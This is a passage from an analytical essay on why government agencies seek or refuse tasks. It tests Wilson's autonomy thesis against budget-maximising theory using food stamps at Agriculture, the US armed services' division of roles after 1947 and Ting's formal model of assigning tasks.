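In September 1975, Earl Butz, the secretary of agriculture, complained to the House Committee on Agriculture, which oversaw him, about food aid's share of his budget. According to the transcript in the committee's *General Agricultural Situation* (1976), he brought a chart of the department's budget on which food aid was by far the largest block. His budget staff had put research, meat inspection and animal health under "other". Butz wanted to move the food aid to the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare (HEW), and called himself the first cabinet member in history who "wants to give away two-thirds of his budget".

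davekasten, summarising Wilson, applies that fraction to food stamps alone. Butz was talking about all domestic food aid, including school meals and a program for mothers and infants. At a White House press conference the next month, whose transcript is in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *Food Stamps* folder, he agreed that the block had grown from $2 billion in 1969 to $11 billion for 1976, and that food stamps accounted for about $6 billion of it. If $11 billion was two-thirds of the budget, food stamps were a little over a third.

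Butz told the committee he would part with so much because any growth in food aid would leave less money and staff for meat inspection and the campaign to rid the country's cattle of brucellosis. The law fixed who was entitled to food aid, so he couldn't cut it, and a court order was about to add at least $600 million to the cost of food stamps. Meanwhile, the White House budget office and Congress were setting ceilings on the department's spending and staff.

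Butz also ran the program's outreach grudgingly. Congress had told the department to seek out eligible people who were not claiming stamps. Butz said he had instructed his staff to do only enough to comply with the law, until a court ordered them to do more and spend the department's own money on it.

This case fits Wilson's claim, but it also fits an empire builder who cared about the money he could direct rather than the total. The executive did resist a program that brought a great deal of money and was far from the core mission. But the money went to recipients, and Butz had little say over how much they got. Even in the mid-1970s, only about 1,500 people in the department worked on food stamps. If the ceilings worked as he feared, keeping the program would leave him less money for everything he could direct, so an empire builder of this kind would have made the same offer.

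At the press conference Butz joked that the Interior Department was always trying to take over half of his department, but "the wrong half". Wilson would expect an executive to talk about turf this way. Butz's offer counts against the simplest version of the budget-maximising view, in which an official's importance rises with the total he spends. But the half he wanted to keep was both the department's traditional work and the part of its budget that he controlled, so the offer can't show whether he cared more about the mission or about the money he could direct.

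### How far the department agreed with him

Butz seems to have pushed for the transfer on his own, not on orders from the White House. He told reporters that he had "strongly recommended" it and that the administration would look at the question later in the year. President Ford's proposal that month would have left the program where it was and tightened eligibility, removing about 3.4 million people from the rolls and saving about $1.2 billion.

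Butz was also less eager for a transfer than his remark about two-thirds of his budget suggests. He said he did not necessarily favour one unless it was part of a complete restructuring of welfare, since his own people were running the program as well as anyone could.

There is little sign that the officials who ran food stamps wanted to lose them. According to a paper in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library, the Food and Nutrition Service, the branch of the Department of Agriculture that ran the program, was looking for ways to make it easier to administer and to bring its eligibility rules closer to those of other benefits. In August 1975, Senator George McGovern released chapters of a departmental report that he said the White House budget office had suppressed. In his *Statement of Senator George McGovern, Releasing Suppressed Chapters of USDA Food Stamp Report* (1975), he argued that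 the chapters refuted "scare charges" about where the program was heading. McGovern was attacking the president at the time, so his account of the suppression is partisan. Still, the department had produced the material he used to defend food stamps.

Other secretaries of agriculture took different positions, as Roth's history shows. Congress authorized the department to run a pilot program in 1959, but under President Eisenhower the department declined to use that authority. Two years later Orville Freeman backed a pilot plan that the department's own economists had worked out. In 1969 Clifford Hardin brought President Nixon a proposal to add $1.7 billion to the food stamp budget and told him that "we must take the leadership ourselves". Hardin then made the main changes by administrative action, without waiting for new legislation. Bob Bergland, who had supported the program in Congress,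 became secretary in 1977 and put other supporters in charge of it.

Hardin's conduct fits poorly with Wilson's claim, because he pursued a large expansion of a task that was already becoming less connected to farming. He may have done so partly because Nixon had promised the department's officials that he would do something about hunger, and a secretary has good reason to please the president. But a committee inside the department had drawn up the plan. Roth does find that the department's administrators were uneasy about welfare and disliked giving out free stamps, but this does not show a settled wish to be rid of the program. Wilson's account is better read as the position of one secretary at a time when food aid was crowding out the rest of his budget.

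### Why Congress kept food stamps at Agriculture

Congress had its own reasons for leaving the program alone. *From Farm to Table* (Hagstrom 1998) explains that farm groups came to value food stamps because the program increased purchases of crops and gave urban and suburban members of Congress a reason to keep voting for farm subsidies as the number of farmers fell. Bob Dole, a Kansas Republican who had voted against the 1964 bill in committee, later led a coalition that promoted both food stamps and farm subsidies.

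The 1964 act came out of such a bargain. Supporters of food stamps held up a tobacco bill, and then traded votes with farm-state members over price supports for wheat and cotton. They had the same advantage in 1977, when Congress needed a general farm bill and could include food stamps in it. Moving the program to HEW would have put these trades at risk, and probably reduced the agriculture committees' influence. When President Trump's first administration proposed moving food stamps, by then called SNAP, to a new welfare department, the chairman of the House Agriculture Committee said that his committee would keep oversight of the program, according to FERN.

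Butz may therefore have been wrong about his department's interests, even if he wanted autonomy. Wilson advises executives to avoid tasks that divide the agency's constituency, but food stamps added a second constituency, in the cities, whose representatives had no other reason to support farm programs. If the department had given up the food stamp program, it could have lost votes for the traditional work that Butz was trying to protect.

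Butz told the committee that HEW did not want food stamps either. Both Wilson and Niskanen would expect HEW to accept the program, because it would have made the department larger without taking it far from its existing welfare work. Butz's remark is slim evidence, and he may have been joking, but if he was right, neither theory explains much about HEW.

### Social Security and disability claims

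A separate service within the Department of Agriculture handled food stamps, so meat inspectors never had to become welfare officers. The program burdened the rest of the department through the budget. At the Social Security Administration, disability insurance changed the staff's relationship with the people they served.

To pay pensions, the agency mostly has to send the right amount on time, since a worker's age and earnings record settle nearly every claim. According to davekasten's retelling of Wilson, staff took such pride in this that they cheered when their offices began opening at night and on weekends. Disability claims are much more contentious. Doctors can disagree about whether a bad back keeps someone from working, and rejected applicants have good reason to fight the decision. Wilson associates the new disability work with missed deadlines, collapsing morale and apparently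 endless conflict with Congress.

The political scientist Martha Derthick studied the agency's troubles in *Agency Under Stress* (1990). According to Carrigan's summary of her argument in *Structured to Fail?* (2012), employees who had thought of themselves as advocates for beneficiaries now had to judge their disability claims. This undermined the agency's identity, and the agency, in Carrigan's words, "was nearly torn apart".

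That is good evidence for Wilson's view of what a foreign task can do to an agency, but much weaker evidence that the agency's executives resisted the task. The Social Security Board, which the Social Security Administration replaced in 1946, had itself recommended disability insurance to Congress. Its officials probably saw little difference in principle between insuring workers against old age and against disability. If so, they judged whether the program suited the agency by its purpose, while the difficulty lay in the daily work. Wilson's rules are of limited help to an executive who can't tell in advance which tasks are foreign.

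Timing also complicates the case. Congress enacted disability insurance in 1956, but the two crises at the centre of Derthick's book came much later. One followed the 1974 launch of Supplemental Security Income, a separate benefit for poor people who are old, blind or disabled. The other arose from a review in the early 1980s of people already receiving disability benefits. In both, elected officials wanted the agency to do a great deal quickly. Haste might have caused some of the missed deadlines even if the work had been familiar.

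### Whether added missions make agencies perform worse

Carrigan's dissertation is the most systematic attempt to find out whether agencies do worse when they combine different kinds of work. He examined 144 federal agencies, using scores that the White House budget office gave to 1,062 programs between 2002 and 2008. The office scored each program out of 100 for how far it achieved its goals, and Carrigan averaged these scores for each agency, giving more weight to programs with more money.

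He then separated out the agencies that ran at least one regulatory program and at least one program of another kind. He also used surveys from 2006 and 2008 that asked federal employees whether they knew how their work related to their agency's goals.

| Kind of agency | Number | Average score for results | Staff who strongly agreed that they knew how their work related to the goals |
|---|---|---|---|
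| Regulatory programs only | 11 | 63.3 | 31.9% |
| No regulatory programs | 95 | 56.2 | 32.3% |
| Both | 38 | 47.9 | 29.1% |

After Carrigan allowed for funding and agencies' political leanings, the combined agencies still scored about 9.5 points lower than the rest, a large gap equal to about a fifth of the average combined agency's score. The gap was the same size when he compared agencies only with others in the same department.

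Combined agencies averaged 49.0 on their regulatory programs and 48.2 on the others, which doesn't support the common explanation that such agencies neglect regulation in favour of their other work. Carrigan tested six other types of program, including grants, loans and research, to see whether agencies that combined them with different work also scored worse. Only one type, services that federal employees provide directly, showed a clear penalty. Much of Social Security's work is of that type, so its experience may be less exceptional than the food stamps case suggests.

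Wilson would expect the damage to come from a weaker sense of mission, and the survey gives this some support. Employees of combined agencies were slightly less likely to see how their work served the agency's goals, and agencies where more staff saw the connection tended to score better. But when Carrigan took these answers into account, the gap shrank only from 9.5 points to 8.2, and when he compared agencies within the same department, the answers made almost no difference. Confusion about goals therefore seems to explain only a small part of the gap.

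The study compares different agencies rather than following one before and after it took on a new mission, and Congress may give awkward combinations of work to agencies whose jobs were already hard. The scores also came from President George W. Bush's budget office, which gave higher ones to agencies with more conservative leanings. Carrigan adjusts for this as far as he can. In a later article, *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (2018), Carrigan finds that agencies running more programs also perform worse, which makes the original result look less like an accident of how he sorted the agencies.

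Even so, he does not conclude that Congress should always separate missions. His main case is the Minerals Management Service, which both promoted offshore oil drilling and regulated its safety until the government broke it up after the Gulf oil spill of 2010. Congress and the Interior Department had combined the offshore work because, before 1982, two agencies had divided it and failed to coordinate. A combined agency may perform worse than the average agency and still do better than two separate agencies would have done with the same tasks.

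An executive has little reason to care about that second comparison. If a new mission worsens his agency's results, Congress and the newspapers will blame him, and nobody will credit him for the coordination failures he prevented. So an agency head can be right to fear a task foreign to his agency even when Congress is right to assign it. But this fear alone isn't evidence for Wilson over Niskanen, because poor results can threaten an agency's budget as well as its independence.

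### Senior executives' own views on spending

In *The Budget-Minimizing Bureaucrat?* (2002), the political scientist Julie Dolan compared the spending preferences of the Senior Executive Service, the government's top layer of managers, with those of the general public. The executives often wanted less spending than the public did.

This is evidence against the view that people who run agencies simply like large government, but it is much weaker evidence about how they behave in office. Niskanen's argument rests on the incentives of the job, and an executive who thinks the government spends too much may still fight for every dollar of his own agency's budget. His staff expect him to, and any money he gives up may just go to another department. He also doesn't set his agency's requests alone, because the White House revises them before they reach Congress.

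Butz told Congress that federal spending was driving inflation and that welfare was almost out of control. At the same hearing he warned against squeezing funds for his meat inspectors. A survey of only his general views would have classed him as a budget minimiser and missed his defence of the programs he saw as his department's purpose.

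## The US armed services and the division of military tasks after 1947

Butz could offer food stamps to another department because his meat inspectors did not need them. The armed services cannot separate their tasks so easily. An army needs ships and aircraft to reach a war, and often needs aircraft overhead once it is fighting, so the service that owns them controls something the army depends on. Wilson used the services in his "Turf" chapter (pages 185–188) to show how agencies behave when they cannot avoid their rivals.

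### The fight over unification

During the Second World War, the Army and the Navy belonged to separate departments, and the Army ran its own air forces. By the end of the war, almost all the Army's leaders wanted to merge the two services under a single chief of staff. Douglas Stuart describes the dispute in a chapter of *Affairs of State* (Marcella 2008). Army planners expected future wars to combine land, sea and air forces, and they thought these forces would need one head. Navy leaders under James Forrestal, the secretary of the navy, feared that the Army and advocates of land-based air power would use a merger to weaken or abolish naval aviation and the Marine Corps.

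The Army was also ready to let its airmen leave. When the Air Force became a separate service in September 1947, it initially received 401,362 of the War Department's 1,070,000 military posts. An executive who simply wanted a large organisation would have fought hard to keep more than a third of his people. But the Army gave up less than it appears, because the airmen had largely run their own affairs during the war and many people already regarded their independence as inevitable.

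Forrestal needed an alternative to merger, and he asked Ferdinand Eberstadt, a Wall Street lawyer and old friend, to design one. In his 1945 report, Eberstadt proposed a network of committees to coordinate the services and did not mention a secretary of defense. In May 1946 President Truman, who favoured the Army's plan, gave up the idea of a powerful chief of staff. But the next month he told Congress that Air Force crews should fly the land-based planes that patrolled the sea and hunted submarines, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Today's 'First Line of Defense'* recounts. According to Time's *ARMY & NAVY*, the Navy continued to defy him only on this issue.

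The National Security Act of 1947 gave the Navy most of what it wanted. The Army and the Navy remained separate, and the Navy's supporters in Congress added specific protections for its aircraft and for the Marines. A new secretary of defense had "general direction, authority, and control" over the services but could do little to constrain them, because each service's own secretary could appeal directly to the president or the budget director.

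Truman appointed Forrestal secretary of defense, although Forrestal had done more than anyone to keep the office weak. Within a year Forrestal was asking for more authority over the services. Few of his other views had changed, which supports Wilson's view that a concern for autonomy comes with an executive's position. In August 1949, after Forrestal had left, Congress gave the secretary explicit control of the budget process and ended the service secretaries' direct access to the president.

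### What each service kept at Key West

The 1947 act left the boundaries between the services vague. Two weeks after it passed, according to Stuart, an Army planning memorandum on a future war gave the Navy no offensive role. In March 1948 Forrestal took the service chiefs to Key West, Florida, to agree on who would do what. That April he issued the resulting document, which gave each service primary functions, for which it was responsible, and collateral functions, in which it could help another.

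| Service | What it kept or gained | What it gave up or had to accept |
|---|---|---|
| Army | Land combat, anti-aircraft artillery, and aircraft that formed part of its land forces | Reliance on the Air Force for close air support and most air transport |
| Navy and Marine Corps | Its carriers, the Marines, and anti-submarine warfare, including the aircraft for it | Air Force primacy in strategic bombing, and a ban on turning the Marines into a second land army |
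| Air Force | Strategic bombing and primary responsibility for defending the country against air attack | Naval aviation under Navy control, and a duty to carry and support the Army |

The Navy had therefore won the argument over patrol planes. This result doesn't test Wilson's claim, because the planes were close to the Navy's core mission and made the Navy larger, so an executive who prized either autonomy or size would have wanted them.

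The rule on collateral functions comes closer to a test of Wilson's claim. A service could cite a collateral function in support of forces it already needed for its primary work, but not as a reason to ask for more. The Navy's potential part in the strategic air campaign was collateral, so on paper it gave the Navy jurisdiction but no grounds for expansion. An executive interested only in size should not have cared much about it, yet the Navy cared a great deal. But the Navy was also planning a carrier large enough to launch atomic bombers, which would have been harder to justify to Congress if the Air Force had sole rights to the targets.

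The Stimson Center calls Key West a weak compromise that gave each service roughly what it wanted and built redundancy into American forces. General Dwight Eisenhower, then the Army's chief of staff, had objected to this kind of duplication before the 1947 act. *Revolt of the Admirals*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports his argument that the country could not afford a Navy that supplied all its own needs. A self-sufficient service does not have to ask a rival for help, but taxpayers bear most of the cost.

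The chiefs did not consider everything settled. General Carl Spaatz, who led the Air Force, indicated that he still thought his service should control all military aircraft, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Revolt of the Admirals*.

### Organisational essence

Morton Halperin, a political scientist who worked in the Pentagon in the 1960s, tried to explain which tasks a service will fight for. In *Bureaucratic Politics and Foreign Policy* (1974), he defined an organisation's "essence" as the dominant group's view of what its missions and capabilities should be. This is similar to Wilson's core mission, but takes into account who holds power inside the agency. Bombing was the essence of the Air Force in the 1950s because bomber pilots ran the service, even though most of its members had never flown a bomber.

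An outsider can identify a service's dominant group from its promotions, without knowing which tasks the service has turned down. Bomber generals held well over half of the Air Force's four-star posts in the early 1960s, and fighter generals displaced them over the next two decades, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *A Changing of the Guard*. An agency's essence can therefore change while its legal jurisdiction stays the same, so a prediction based on the Air Force of 1960 might fail for the Air Force of 1980.

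Halperin argues that an organisation fights hardest for the functions that belong to its essence and is often indifferent to the rest. It will take on a new function if refusing would damage its standing with senior officials, or if the function would bring in money for the activities it prefers. The second exception partly supports the budget-maximising view, since an agency may accept work outside its essence to fund its core activities.

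Halperin also observed that military services will often choose a smaller budget with more control instead of a larger one with less. This is almost exactly Wilson's ranking of motives, and Halperin published it four years before *The Investigators*. The 1960s provide a rough illustration. Under Robert McNamara, secretary of defense from 1961 to 1968, the services had larger budgets but lost many decisions about weapons to his civilian analysts, and senior officers resented him for it. However, nobody offered them the smaller budgets of the 1950s in return for their old freedom. Officers could complain about losing control and still keep the money, so their resentment is weaker evidence than giving up money would have been.

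### Airlift and sealift

Airlift and sealift, the transport of troops and equipment by air and sea, mostly serve the Army. Ting reports Wilson's observation that the Air Force has historically neglected airlift and the Navy has neglected sealift, although each task is technically close to the service's other work and could have enlarged its budget. If the Navy's leaders had mainly wanted a larger service, we would expect them to have asked for cargo ships.

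Organizational essence explains the Air Force's neglect of airlift fairly well. Transport and bomber pilots have the same basic skills, but the Air Force's leaders had not built their careers on moving another service's tanks. The Army fights the battle and gets the credit if the tanks arrive on time, while the Air Force gets the blame if they arrive late. The similarity between the tasks is therefore a poor guide to whether a service will want both.

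The Navy's handling of its own transport aircraft fits this explanation. In 1948 Forrestal merged the Navy's air transport service with the Air Force's, under an Air Force commander, to save money. The Navy lost the general job of moving people and cargo, but kept the transport it needed for its internal administration and on routes that only it used. This division closely matches Wilson's advice, but because Forrestal imposed it, it is weak evidence of what the admirals would have chosen.

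Ting doubts that a "sense of mission" explains such cases, because an agency's sense of mission is as hard to judge in advance as technical similarity. He suggests that an agency may instead fear losing slack, the part of its budget it can spend as it likes. If Congress knows what cargo planes cost, it can pay for exactly those planes and leave the Air Force with no more slack than before. If the Air Force's total budget is capped, it is worse off, since each cargo plane takes the place of a bomber. Butz had made the same complaint about food stamps.

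Tight budgets can't fully explain the shortage of airlift, because it lasted for a decade after money became plentiful. The Korean War tripled military budgets after 1950, yet in January 1961 President Kennedy still found airlift so inadequate that he ordered an increase in his first State of the Union address. However, the Air Force spent much of the new money on bombers and missiles that the White House wanted, so the shortage did not reflect the Air Force's preferences alone.

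### Guarding a task without valuing it

Close air support means attacking enemy forces near friendly troops, which requires pilots to coordinate with soldiers on the ground. The Air Force's low opinion of it dates from the Second World War. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command, air leaders believed strategic bombing had won the war. When studies found the bombing less effective than these leaders had claimed, they blamed the diversion of aircraft to support the Army and the Navy.

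They may well have sincerely believed this. *The Bureaucrat's Ten Commandments* (Gelb and Halperin, 1972) explains foreign policy by officials' beliefs about what is right as well as by their organisations' interests. An air general who thought that bombing factories would save more soldiers than bombing trenches would have neglected close air support even if he had no interest in autonomy. But that belief doesn't explain why he would object to the Army providing that support itself.

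The Army tried to provide its own close air support in the 1960s, when it began to build up armed helicopters. The Air Force responded by developing the A-10, a slow, heavily armoured plane designed for that mission. Air & Space Forces Magazine traces the plane to this dispute, which followed what it calls a determined effort by the Army to create a new air corps. The Air Force acted because it feared the Army might become a rival if it did the work well, not because it had come to value the work itself.

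Two of Wilson's working rules, to avoid tasks far from the core mission and to fight off rivals for existing ones, work badly together in close air support. An executive who follows both keeps the task, gives it little money and few good people, and stops anyone else from doing it better. If the agency followed only the first rule, it would hand the task to someone who wanted it, and if it followed only the second, it would at least have a reason to perform the task well enough to keep it. The soldiers who depend on close air support suffer as a result, and they have no say in the Air Force's budget or promotions.

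The Navy also resisted losing sealift, although sealift had never ranked high among its priorities. In the early 1980s, Pentagon leaders planned to combine the Navy's sealift command with the Army command that managed transport by land. The Navy opposed the plan and turned to its allies in Congress, which passed a law in 1982 forbidding the merger.

An overseer can remedy this by making the threat of a rival credible. The Army got the A-10, a purpose-built support plane, only after it had started to build helicopters as an alternative. This is an argument for tolerating some of the overlap that the Stimson Center criticises, although the country paid for both.

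The services sometimes give up tasks they don't value. In 1966 the chiefs of the Army and the Air Force agreed that the Army would hand over its larger transport planes and the Air Force would drop its claims to most helicopters. The agreement gave both services a clearer boundary between their tasks.

In October 1994, General Merrill McPeak, the Air Force's chief of staff, went further and proposed that his service give up close air support altogether. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that he also wanted the Army to transfer its theatre air defences to the Air Force and cancel its deep-attack missile. He was offering a task his service had never prized in return for work nearer its core mission and the removal of a competing weapon. Wilson would expect an executive to want that bargain, but to argue for it earlier in his term. McPeak made the speech in his last two weeks as chief, when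 he had less to fear from his colleagues, so the proposal shows what he thought and not what his service was prepared to do.

### The case for money

The services also fought over money in these years, which explains a good deal of their behaviour. The Navy had opposed unification out of fear for its independence, but according to the Naval History and Heritage Command it also feared that most of the post-war funding would go to the Army and its airmen. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Establishment* reports that Air Force leaders worried that the Navy's planned supercarriers would absorb money they needed for their own expansion.

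The quarrel became public in 1949. On 18 April the Navy laid the keel of its first supercarrier, the *United States*. Five days later Louis Johnson, Forrestal's successor, cancelled it without consulting the Navy's civilian or military head, and the secretary of the navy resigned. The ship had been competing for funds with the B-36, the Air Force's new long-range bomber. An aide in the Navy Department then circulated an anonymous document alleging corruption in the bomber's purchase. A House committee investigated and found no evidence of it. The Navy's senior officer, Admiral Louis Denfeld, used the hearings to attack the carrier's cancellation, and Truman removed him. The press called the affair the "revolt of the admirals".

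The carrier would have given the Navy a larger budget, a share in the atomic mission, and an answer to anyone who thought naval aviation obsolete. Because Johnson's decision threatened all three at once, Denfeld never had to choose among them, and his testimony can't show which mattered most to him.

The easing of the services' rivalry during the Korean War favours the budget explanation. After the war began in June 1950, budgets tripled, and there was enough money for both the carriers and the bombers. The rivalry eased although nobody had redrawn the boundaries set at Key West. If the services had been fighting mainly for exclusive control of their work, more money should not have calmed them so quickly.

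Wilson's defenders can partly answer this by arguing that, under a tight budget ceiling, a service that loses a weapon may also lose the mission that goes with it, so executives who care about autonomy have to fight for money as well. The Korean War also eased the Navy's fears, because carrier aircraft proved useful by providing most of the air support for ground troops in the war's early days. A naval officer might therefore have felt more secure about his service's future in 1951 than in 1949. But if services have to fight for money to protect their autonomy, most of their budget battles can't be used as evidence that they value autonomy over size. The main remaining evidence is the neglected transport tasks and a few trades.

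### What the Goldwater-Nichols Act changed

The 1947 system relied on the services to cooperate voluntarily, which Stuart regards as its most pervasive defect. Later reforms strengthened the secretary of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the committee of service heads, but an officer's career still depended on his own service. An officer who spent two years on the joint staff and conceded some of his service's claims then returned to be judged by that service, so ambitious officers tended to avoid joint posts.

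Congress changed those incentives in 1986 with the Goldwater-Nichols Act. Officers now had to serve in a joint post before becoming generals or admirals, unless the secretary of defense granted a waiver. The act also set a standard that officers on the joint staff should be promoted at least as often as those on their own service's headquarters staff. A service that sent its weakest officers to joint posts would have trouble meeting that standard.

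The act also strengthened the joint commanders, who lead forces from several services in a region or for a particular function. Orders now went from the president through the secretary of defense to these commanders, bypassing the service chiefs. Each commander gained clear authority over all the forces assigned to him. The chairman became the president's principal military adviser, a role the chiefs had previously filled as a group, when they tended to settle on advice all of them could accept.

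This gave more power to the people who suffered when a service neglected a task. A regional commander needs his troops to arrive and aircraft to support them, and he has much less reason to care which service gets the credit. The act also repealed the 1982 law that had protected the Navy's sealift command from consolidation. In 1987 the Pentagon set up a joint Transportation Command to bring air, sea and land transport together.

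The act changed how officers from different services worked together far more than it changed which service was responsible for which task. The services kept the job of recruiting, training and equipping their forces. A joint commander can direct the cargo planes he has been given, but the Air Force still largely decides how many to request. The service chiefs were still arguing over close air support when McPeak gave his speech, eight years after the act. In 2008, *A New Look at Roles and Missions*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, described the division of roles made at Key West and a follow-up meeting as essentially still in force.

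It is also hard to say how much of the later cooperation the act caused. The Air Force had already agreed in the early 1980s to arm some B-52 bombers with anti-ship missiles to help the Navy. Air & Space Forces Magazine described this arrangement and plans for officers to attend one another's schools. Some senior officers evidently saw advantages in working together before Congress required it.

Reformers have often proposed a similar law for the rest of the government. Marcella thinks the comparison fails because civilian departments have separate authority, money and staff, and the constitution's framers deliberately avoided concentrating power in the executive. The services all answer to one secretary, and their officers spend their careers in a system where rank determines almost everything, so Congress could change their behaviour by changing what earned a promotion. Two agencies in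 different departments have no common superior below the president who could enforce such a rule.

The obstacle is smaller inside a single department. Because the attorney general oversaw both the FBI and the DEA, he was better placed to change the promotion rules that had hampered their joint task forces.

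## Formal models and a laboratory test of sharing a task

Wilson thought an executive might refuse a new task because it would blur the agency's mission, cost more than it brought in, or expose the agency to failure. In most of the cases so far, more than one of these reasons could explain what the executive did. The political scientist Michael Ting argues in a note to his paper on jurisdictions that Wilson left all three explanations incomplete.

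The argument from mission works only if one can tell beforehand which tasks belong together, and that is often hard. In the 1930s, policymakers could not easily tell whether the Food and Drug Administration or the Federal Trade Commission should regulate advertising for food and drugs. The Forest Service has performed many dissimilar tasks with great success. Anyone who blames Social Security's troubles on a task foreign to its mission has to explain, without relying on hindsight, why varied work did not harm the Forest Service in the same way.

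The argument from cost needs a reason why a legislature that wanted the task done would not pay for it. Ting considers one possible reason, that an agency may have to bear new costs for some time before the legislature raises its budget. But if the legislature knows what the work costs, the agency may really be worried about losing slack, as Ting suggested about airlift.

How much an agency should fear failure depends on the punishment. The risk of a corruption scandal was a better reason for Hoover to refuse narcotics cases if Congress would have responded by cutting the bureau's budget or restricting its powers than if it would only have criticized him. Every task can fail, so without some account of the penalty, fear of failure could explain the refusal of any task.

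### Ting's model of task assignment

Ting's own model has a legislature and two tasks, each of which either succeeds or fails. The legislature first decides whether to give both tasks to one agency or split them between two. It then sets budgets and may promise rewards for success. Finally, the agencies decide how much effort to put into their tasks. The legislature sees whether a task succeeded but not how hard the agency tried.

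Effort is a number between 0 and 1 that equals the probability of success. The cost of effort is its square times a constant that is larger for harder tasks, so doubling the effort quadruples the cost. The agency pays this cost out of its budget and keeps whatever it doesn't spend as slack.

Ting assumes that an agency with two tasks can move money freely between them, and defends this assumption with the example of California's transport department in the 1990s. State legislators tried to impose a new accounting system to make sure the department followed their spending wishes, but had limited success. A consultancy that investigated could not find a consistent measure of the department's output.

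The legislature values each success at 1. An agency may place a higher or lower value on success, perhaps because of pressure from interest groups or the president. If the cost constant is *m*, the legislature's gain from effort *e* is *e* − *me*², which is highest when *e* = 1/(2*m*). An agency that values success at *v* will choose effort of *v*/(2*m*) if it has enough money, so it wants more effort than the legislature does when *v* is above 1 and less when *v* is below 1.

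Ting assumes that combining the tasks neither saves money nor changes what the agency wants. In his model, the legislature combines or separates them only to get closer to the effort it wants.

### An illustration without rewards

As an invented example, suppose that *m* is 1 and that the legislature cannot offer rewards. The legislature wants effort of 0.5 on each task, which would cost 0.25 per task, or 0.5 in all. The agency values success at 1.6 on task one and at 0.4 on task two. With unlimited money it would choose efforts of 0.8 and 0.2.

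If the legislature gives one agency both tasks and a budget of 0.5, the agency spends all of it. Because the agency values task one four times as highly as task two, it puts four times as much effort into task one, about 0.69 compared with 0.17. Costs rise with the square of effort, so about 94 per cent of the money goes to task one.

If there are two agencies with these values, the legislature can give the first a budget of 0.25, which buys the effort of 0.5 that it wants. The second agency will not raise its effort above 0.2 however much money it has, so the legislature gives it 0.04, the cost of that effort.

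| Arrangement | Effort on task one | Effort on task two | Total budget | Expected successes minus budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agency, budget of 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| One agency, budget that suits the legislature best | 0.59 | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Two agencies | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.41 |

Giving the tasks to separate agencies works better because the legislature can control the money for each task. Task two still gets much less effort than the legislature wants, but the agency that likes task one can no longer spend the money for task two.

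That agency would have preferred to have both tasks. With task one alone, it expects a value of 1.6 × 0.5, or 0.8. With both tasks and a budget of 0.37, it expects about 1.0, mainly because it can spend more on task one. Halperin described this situation, in which an organisation accepts a function outside its essence to pay for the activities it prefers.

A small change would make the agency refuse task two. Suppose that success on task two adds nothing to the agency's payoff, while failure subtracts 0.4. The difference between success and failure is still 0.4, so the agency chooses the same efforts as before and the legislature has no reason to change its plans. But the agency is likely to fail at task two, and failure now lowers its payoff. Its expected payoff with both tasks falls to about 0.6, which is less than the 0.8 it gets from task one alone.

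So an agency may seek or refuse a task it means to neglect, depending on whether it would get credit for success or blame for failure. Airlift, which brings the Air Force more blame than credit, looks like a task an agency would refuse. This distinction partly completes Wilson's argument from failure. It also means that an outsider can try to anticipate an agency's response to an offer by looking at how its overseers have treated success and failure in similar work.

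### When one agency is better

Ting proves that without rewards the legislature never does better by combining tasks, however many there are. With rewards, the legislature should still separate two tasks if the agency wants at least as much effort as the legislature does on either one, but it should combine them if the agency wants less effort than the legislature does on both.

Combining the tasks in one agency helps because the legislature can offer a reward that the agency receives only if both succeed. For example, an agency that values success at 0.4 on each task would choose effort of 0.2 on both without rewards. With two separate agencies, the legislature does best by promising each about 0.07 for success, which raises effort to 0.23. With one agency, it can promise 0.67 if both tasks succeed and nothing otherwise. Effort on one task then makes effort on the other more worthwhile,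 and the agency raises both to 0.3. The legislature has to pay the reward only 9 per cent of the time. After budgets and rewards, it gains 0.36, compared with 0.33 from separate agencies.

Ting suggests that this could explain why even an agency that maximises its budget would resist new tasks, since the legislature's saving comes out of the agency's rewards. That is true if effort stays the same. Getting effort of 0.3 from two separate agencies would take 0.12 in expected rewards, twice as much as from one. But because a single agency needs less reward for the same effort, the legislature seeks more effort from it. In the illustration, the single agency expects 0.06 in rewards, while two separate agencies would have expected a total of 0.03. The single agency therefore has no reason to resist the new task, so Ting's explanation can't hold for every agency.

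The model also can't be used to test whether agencies prefer autonomy or size, because it treats all of an agency's rewards as interchangeable. Ting interprets these rewards broadly, to include lighter oversight, more autonomy for programs, friendly appointees and generous future budgets.

### What jurisdictions show about agencies

Agencies in Ting's model have no say in which tasks they get. The legislature assigns tasks based on how it expects the agencies to behave. If real legislatures do anything similar, we can't infer what an agency's executives wanted from the tasks it has. An agency may lack an obvious task because it resisted taking it on, or because Congress expected it to do the work badly and never offered it the task. Only the first would be evidence for Wilson, and we would need memos, testimony or evidence of lobbying to tell which one happened.

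Ting applies this reasoning to close air support. The Air Force prefers to attack targets farther behind the front, which takes larger and more expensive aircraft, requires less coordination with other services, and carries less risk of hitting friendly troops. If it controlled all military aircraft, it would probably divert money from close air support to those attacks. Marine pilots, by contrast, train as infantry and often also as the controllers who direct air strikes from the ground. Congress therefore has a reason to let the Marines keep their own aircraft, whatever the Air Force's leaders say they want, although critics have called it wasteful for each of the four military services to run what amounts to its own air force.

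He predicts from the model that Congress will give a new task to an existing agency if that agency wants less done than Congress does, and set up a new agency if the existing one would want more. He also predicts that Congress will merge agencies that want less done than it does and split those that want more. His examples include the separation of the Air Force from the Army in 1947, the creation of NASA out of several older bodies between 1958 and 1960, and the FBI's work on organised crime.

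These examples do not test the model, and the last one fits it awkwardly. Under the model, tasks should be combined only when the agency is less keen than Congress on all of them, but Hoover was reluctant to pursue crime syndicates and not bank robbers. Ting proposes a test that would use presidents' positions as a rough measure of what agencies want and roll-call votes as a measure of what Congress wants.

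Food stamps don't fit the model well either. The model's main argument for moving them to another department depends on the freedom to shift funds between programs. Earl Butz wanted more spent on meat inspection than the budget ceilings allowed, but he could not take food stamp money for his inspectors.

Ting also leaves out any benefit from having one agency coordinate related tasks. Carrigan (2018), in *Clarity or collaboration*, includes that benefit in a formal model. In the model, as in his work on offshore drilling, a single agency can be the better choice even though competing missions harm its performance.

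### A model of refusing to share

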